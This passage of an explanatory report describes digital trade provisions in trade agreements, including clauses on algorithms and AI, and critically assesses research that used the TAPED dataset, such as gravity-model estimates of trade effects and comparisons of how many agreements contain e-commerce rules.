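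China has been even more cautious. By November 2023 it had e-commerce chapters in at least nine agreements, but data-flow commitments in only three: RCEP, the upgrade of its agreement with New Zealand, and its agreement with the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union. RCEP's articles on data flows and localization are binding, but their exceptions leave the parties wide discretion, particularly over national security. RCEP's e-commerce chapter is also excluded from dispute settlement, though after a general review, parties can agree to end the exclusion among themselves.

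China applied to join the CPTPP in September 2021. Joining would mean accepting much stricter rules on data. Burri and colleagues consider its admission unlikely because of political friction with important members and because Chinese law is far from what the treaty requires.

Many poorer countries have had little part in this. In *Trade, Law and Development*, Burri finds that only 27 agreements with digital trade provisions include a least developed country, the UN's category for the poorest states. Africa and the Caribbean have had practically no influence on the rules. Burri and colleagues note that some governments want to understand the effects of digital trade before they commit, which seems reasonable given how hard it is to leave a treaty.

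### Algorithms and artificial intelligence

Some source-code clauses now extend to algorithms, the procedures that programs carry out. A regulator may want to examine an algorithm without reading every line of code, for instance to find out why a lending program rejects certain applicants. The USMCA was an early example of such a clause. Schär notes that it protects the algorithms expressed in source code as well as the code itself.

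By November 2023, at least six agreements referred separately to algorithms: the USMCA, the US–Japan agreement, Singapore's DEAs with South Korea and the United Kingdom, and the United Kingdom's agreements with New Zealand and with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The UK–New Zealand agreement is not on the authors' list of binding source-code clauses, so a reference to algorithms may not always mean a ban on demanding them.

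Provisions on AI itself are softer. Burri and colleagues give no total, and a count from TAPED would probably be too low because the team did not code most older agreements for AI provisions. Most of the provisions are in DEAs, though the New Zealand–UK trade agreement also has one. The parties typically promise to cooperate on frameworks for the "trusted, safe and responsible" use of AI. The Singapore–UK DEA goes furthest, with cooperation on ethical use, unintended bias, technical standards, algorithmic transparency, joint testing and investment. None of the AI provisions that Burri and colleagues had seen by November 2023 mentioned human rights or privacy.

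The Singapore–UK agreement has a binding clause that limits when a government can demand source code or algorithms, and a promise to cooperate on making algorithms more transparent. If the two conflicted, the binding clause would have more legal force, unless one of the treaty's exceptions applied.

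## What have other researchers done with TAPED, and do their results hold?

Political scientists have mostly used TAPED to explain why some agreements contain more digital trade rules than others, while economists have used it to test whether the rules increase trade. The work on how the rules spread is fairly reliable as description, but the evidence that they increase trade is much weaker.

### Why the clauses spread

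In their chapter on data flows, Elsig and Klotz used TAPED to work out which governments write the rules that others copy. Of the 99 agreements from 2000 to 2018 with at least one data-related provision, 72 had an e-commerce chapter. They compared 62 English-language chapters using plagiarism software that detected runs of six or more identical words. The chapters formed five clusters. One centred on the United States and Singapore, three centred on Australia, Canada and the EU respectively, and the fifth contained the CPTPP and several treaties by its members, with the USMCA close to them. Shared wording does not prove which government insisted on it, and the comparison left out chapters available only in Spanish, so it may understate the role of Latin American governments.

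Lee (2023), of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, reached what looks like the opposite result in *Data Regulation through Trade Agreements*. Lee examined whether China, the EU and the United States were building rival blocs of data rules. In the November 2022 version of TAPED, 134 of 379 agreements had data provisions. Lee identified the agreement that introduced each type of provision and mapped which countries later adopted it. The resulting network had no clusters, so Lee concluded that separate regimes were not emerging.

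Both findings can be right, because Elsig and Klotz compared wording while Lee compared answers to TAPED's questions, and two treaties can get the same "yes" for very different clauses. In Lee's data, 8 of China's 11 agreements with data protection provisions have hard ones, compared with 3 of 20 for the EU and 2 of 15 for the United States. China's treaties do not necessarily protect privacy better, because they often oblige each party to protect data in line with its own laws, which a government can do without changing anything. Lee discusses such differences at length, but the network cannot show them.

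Lee also names the United States as the main rule-maker, because its agreements introduced seven new types of data provision, compared with two for the EU and one for China. But Singapore also introduced seven, according to a footnote, and at least five of the American ones come from the 2000 agreement with Jordan. That agreement was the first with an e-commerce provision, so it was bound to introduce several types. The shared wording that Elsig and Klotz found is better evidence of American influence.

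Some of Lee's details depend on how TAPED records treaties. Lee dates the first localization clause to the Pacific Alliance's 2014 protocol, probably because its TAPED row keeps the original date even though the members amended the text in 2015. Lee's tables list all four of China's data-flow provisions in e-commerce chapters as soft. These presumably include RCEP's, which Burri and colleagues later listed as binding.

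In their working paper on the WTO, Elsig and Klotz asked whether governments that are active there also sign trade agreements with deeper digital rules. They counted each member's interventions on e-commerce in 814 sets of meeting minutes. They then used the 2020 release of TAPED (347 agreements, 183 with digital provisions) to compare the average number of interventions by an agreement's parties with the depth of its digital provisions. They measured depth in three ways: a simple count of 99 items, a count that gave soft and mixed commitments half the weight of hard ones, and a statistical scale that gave rare provisions more weight.

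The result was the same for all three measures. Agreements whose parties had intervened more than average were seven percentage points more likely to be in the deepest quarter. The difference was eight points where an above-average share of the parties had joined the Information Technology Agreement, a 1996 WTO deal that abolished tariffs on many computer and telecommunications products.

It is hard to tell whether speaking at the WTO itself affects the depth of a country's digital trade provisions, because a government that cares about digital trade will probably raise it in Geneva and also put it in its treaties. Elsig and Klotz controlled for trade in IT products, internet use and American participation, among other things, but they acknowledge that a stronger causal claim would need an instrumental variable, something that affects how often a country speaks at the WTO but has no other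 connection to its treaties. They also found that interventions predicted how deep an agreement's digital provisions were but not whether it had any, and they left the reason to future research.

*Digital provision inclusion in trade agreements* (2025), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, tests whether digital provisions follow the same pattern as trade, which is usually greater between large economies and smaller between distant ones. The author split 404 agreements that took effect between 2000 and 2023 into more than 5,000 country pairs and counted the TAPED items in each pair's agreement. Pairs with larger economies had more digital provisions, as expected, but so did pairs that were further apart. The article cites Burri and Polanco's 2020 paper for the data, but it lists 125 items, close to the 124 in the November 2023 release, so the author probably used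 that release.

Splitting each treaty into pairs of countries gives treaties with many members a lot of weight. RCEP's fifteen members form 105 pairs, all with the same text, but the author got similar results with one observation per agreement. A bigger problem is that TAPED starts in 2000. Many rich countries already had trade agreements with their neighbours by then, so their new ones were often with distant partners, signed just as digital rules were becoming common. The data also cover only countries that signed an agreement. The study shows that long-distance agreements have more digital rules, not that distance is irrelevant to digital trade, though the article's subtitle, "the death of (digital) distance", might suggest it.

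### Do "AI-related" provisions increase trade?

In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a paper from the Brussels think tank European Centre for International Political Economy, Sisto and van der Marel (2025) make the most ambitious claim about trade. They chose TAPED because the World Bank's database of trade agreements doesn't record digital provisions comprehensively. They selected 22 items as "AI-related" and, after removing expired agreements, found 537 such provisions in 137 agreements. Of the provisions, 324 (60%) were hard and 213 (40%) soft.

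They estimated the effects with a gravity model, which in its basic form predicts trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them. Modern versions replace most of these variables with fixed effects, which are separate constants for each exporter in each year, each importer in each year and each pair of countries. The yearly constants absorb anything that affects all of a country's trade, such as a recession. The constant for each pair absorbs whatever stays the same between two countries, such as distance or a shared language. Sisto and van der Marel also gave each pair its own time trend. In simplified form, their model is:

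exports = exp(a × agreement + b × depth + other agreements + fixed effects and trends) × error

"Agreement" is 1 if the two countries share a treaty with AI-related provisions, and "depth" measures how many of these provisions the treaty has, on a scale from 0 to 1. For hard provisions, a was −0.026 and b was 0.150. Their sum is 0.124, and exp(0.124) is about 1.13, or about 13% more trade in AI-intensive sectors. The same calculation for soft provisions gives about 12%.

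These percentages are for an agreement at the very top of the scale. By the same formula, one halfway up would come with only about 5% more trade. The estimates are also uncertain. The p-values for depth, which give the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, are 0.053 for hard provisions and 0.074 for soft ones. Both miss the usual 0.05 threshold. (The paper labels these figures as standard errors, but they match its significance stars only as p-values.)

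The paper's main message, that soft provisions work nearly as well as hard ones, is based on the similarity between 13% and 12%. But Sisto and van der Marel estimated the two effects separately, and agreements with many hard provisions tend to have many soft ones too, so each estimate may include some of the other type's effect. They put both types in the same regression for individual subjects, but they don't report doing so for overall depth.

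### What the 22 items measure

The results by subject show more clearly what is behind the overall estimates. The coefficients are for depth, with p-values in brackets.

| Group | Items | Hard provisions | Soft provisions | Hard coefficient | Soft coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs duties | 2 | 97 | 0 | 0.149 (0.023) | – |
| Data protection | 4 | 84 | 106 | 0.197 (0.043) | 0.106 (0.122) |
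| Data flows and localization | 3 | 30 | 28 | −0.049 (0.379) | 0.088 (0.067) |
| New data and AI issues | 6 | 13 | 51 | 0.055 (0.417) | 0.124 (0.043) |
| Intellectual property | 7 | 100 | 28 | 0.071 (0.226) | −0.045 (0.559) |

Only one of the 22 items mentions AI. It can have had almost no effect on the estimates, because it is coded only for agreements signed after 2021 and the paper's trade data end in 2020.

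The same limit affects the rest of the "new data and AI issues" group. Sisto and van der Marel attribute the group's soft effect to standards, interoperability and data innovation. But the 2025 codebook also applies the post-2021 limit to standards and competition policy, and Lee's table for the same TAPED release has no data-innovation provisions and only 12 on open government data. If the codebook is right, most of the group's pre-2021 provisions must concern electronic government procurement, a much older subject.

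The customs duties group covers bans on duties for electronic transmissions and rules on valuing discs and other media that carry software. Sisto and van der Marel describe the group as covering goods essential for AI development and compare it to the Information Technology Agreement, but neither provision concerns tariffs on chips or computers. Repeating WTO members' existing promise on electronic transmissions in a PTA also seems unlikely to raise trade in AI-intensive sectors by more than a tenth. More likely, agreements with this clause are also ambitious in other ways that raise trade.

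All 97 customs provisions count as hard because, according to the paper, that group has no soft category. Of the remaining provisions, 52% are hard and 48% are soft.

Many of the hard data protection provisions are not promises to protect data either. In Lee's table, the four items in this group have 122 hard entries, 55 of them for data protection "as a least restrictive measure". Lee explains that in EU agreements these tend to be exceptions that let a government restrict trade when necessary to protect privacy. Items in the group also overlap, so one privacy article can count several times.

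For data flows, soft provisions appear to raise trade while hard ones do not. Sisto and van der Marel suggest that in new areas, cooperation may help even when it is difficult to enforce. Timing may also explain the result, because most hard data-flow clauses from before 2020 date from the late 2010s, which left little time for an effect to show up in the data.

The definition of "AI-intensive" is also broad. It covers industries in which the share of firms using at least one AI technology was at or above the median in a 2021 European survey. The share was 28% in IT services but only 7% in real estate and in wood and paper products. The group also includes chemicals, machinery and vehicles. Applying these figures back to 2000 assumes that the industries using AI in 2021 were already the ones most sensitive to digital rules two decades earlier.

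### How well the estimates survive the authors' own checks

Sisto and van der Marel ran several robustness checks, some of which support their results. The results by subject changed little when they controlled for globalization and for whether two countries regulate data in similar ways, although the effect of soft provisions about new issues became weaker. Dropping the three industries with the lowest AI use also made little difference. When they used data from every fourth year, to allow for slow adjustment, the overall coefficients were 0.164 for hard provisions and 0.132 for soft ones, close to the originals.

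Their best evidence comes from a model covering all industries. It compares industries within the same pair of countries in the same year, so a general improvement in relations between the two countries cannot explain the result. Deeper agreements were associated with more trade in industries that use more AI, with p-values below 0.01 for both hard and soft provisions. This shows that these industries did better than others, but not that total trade rose. To convert the result into percentages, they multiplied it by the average number of digital agreements per country (12.17). That number is unrelated to the depth of a single agreement, so the resulting figures of 12.5–13.5% and 8.5% do not independently confirm the main estimates. Industries that use AI probably also depend on digital technology in general, and the model cannot separate the effects of the two.

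The checks on timing are less favourable. When the authors added depth from four years earlier, neither the earlier nor the current values were significant. They also added depth from four years in the future as a placebo test, since provisions should not affect trade before they exist. The text reports no such effect, but the annex shows a coefficient of 0.239 for future hard provisions, with a p-value of 0.096, a level the paper treats as significant elsewhere. The coefficient for current depth was close to zero.

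Countries whose trade was already growing may have been more likely to sign deep agreements, or firms may have acted in anticipation of them. These regressions undermine the claim that the provisions caused the increase, but they do not prove either explanation, because they have less than a quarter of the observations in the main regression and give imprecise estimates.

The paper also confuses two releases of TAPED. It cites the November 2022 version, which had 116 items, but gives the number of agreements as "over 430", which fits the version released a year later. This probably makes little difference, since many of the older agreements added in between had no digital provisions. The treatment of "mixed" commitments could matter more. TAPED still had this grade in January 2022, but the paper mentions only hard and soft commitments. Lee's tables also have only two grades, so the TAPED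 team may have merged the mixed grade into the others by November. If not, the way the authors sorted mixed provisions could change both estimates.

Sisto and van der Marel treat "hard" provisions as enforceable, as TAPED's early codebooks did, but coders classified provisions mainly by their verbs. The coefficients would stay the same if this interpretation were corrected, but they would largely show the difference between mandatory and softer wording. Sisto and van der Marel could have used TAPED's separate columns on dispute settlement to test whether enforcement matters.

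### A study that finds less trade

In *E-Commerce Provisions and Free Trade Agreements*, Guimbard and Umana-Dajud (2026) did test dispute settlement, using their own dataset. They used an algorithm to search 449 trade agreements from 1957 to 2017 and found 76 with e-commerce provisions. By their estimates, country pairs with such an agreement traded about 22% less in goods than pairs with other trade agreements, but about 18% more than pairs with no agreement. Neither the number of provisions nor dispute settlement changed the result.

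The 22% gap probably reflects which countries sign these agreements. Country pairs whose agreements had e-commerce provisions traded about a quarter as much with each other as pairs with other agreements, and were on average about 7,400 kilometres apart, compared with 3,900. (The difference in distance also supports the pattern in the *European Journal of International Relations* article.) The model controls for distance but not for historical ties or other lasting differences between pairs. When Guimbard and Umana-Dajud added a fixed effect for each pair to account for these, the coefficient went from −0.245 to 0.036, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

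Guimbard and Umana-Dajud prefer the version without fixed effects for country pairs, because few pairs gained an e-commerce agreement during the period and estimates based on so few changes are unreliable. This reasonable objection also applies to Sisto and van der Marel, who used both fixed effects and a separate trend for each pair. The two papers also measure different things. Guimbard and Umana-Dajud studied all goods trade up to 2015 and mainly tested whether having e-commerce provisions matters, while Sisto and van der Marel studied the depth of provisions and selected goods and services up to 2020. Together, the papers give little reason to expect a large effect on trade in general.

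The effect may depend on income. Guimbard and Umana-Dajud estimate that e-commerce provisions raise trade when the two countries' combined income is high enough, perhaps because both need good digital infrastructure and capable regulators. *The Impact of Digital Technology on Digital Trade and Welfare* (2026), a study of Central Asia and neighbouring countries, suggests that infrastructure matters more than treaties for developing economies. In its simulations, bringing the region's infrastructure closer together raises digital services exports by about $915 million a year, with a 95% confidence interval of $494 million to $1,397 million.

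### Why the counts differ

Guimbard and Umana-Dajud searched a different set of agreements from Monteiro and Teh but reached the same total, 76. Marc Froese, a political scientist, found a share of about 27% among 288 agreements, which is similar to Monteiro and Teh's. TAPED's best-known total is much higher because its scope is broader.

| Count | What it includes | Agreements examined | Agreements found |
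|---|---|---|---|
| Monteiro and Teh | Mostly explicit e-commerce provisions | 275 in force and notified by May 2017 | 76 (28%) |
| Guimbard and Umana-Dajud | E-commerce provisions found by algorithm | 449 from 1957 to 2017 | 76 (17%) |
| TAPED, October 2019 | Specific e-commerce provisions | 345 since 2000 | 107 (31%) |
| TAPED, October 2019 | Any provision related to digital trade | 345 since 2000 | 182 (53%) |
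| Lee, from TAPED | Data provisions | 379 since 2000 | 134 (35%) |

With the narrower definition, TAPED's share is only a few percentage points above Monteiro and Teh's. TAPED leaves out agreements from before 2000, which rarely mention e-commerce, and that could easily explain the remaining gap.

The starting date alone can make a large difference to the percentage. Guimbard and Umana-Dajud's 76 agreements are 17% of all the agreements in their data but 44% of those signed since 2001.

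Adding up provisions can mislead even when researchers agree on which treaties to include. Elsig and Klotz point out that a simple count treats every provision as equally important, so they also used a scale that gives rare provisions more weight. Sisto and van der Marel's depth measure has no such weighting, so a rule on valuing software discs adds as much as a ban on demanding source code.
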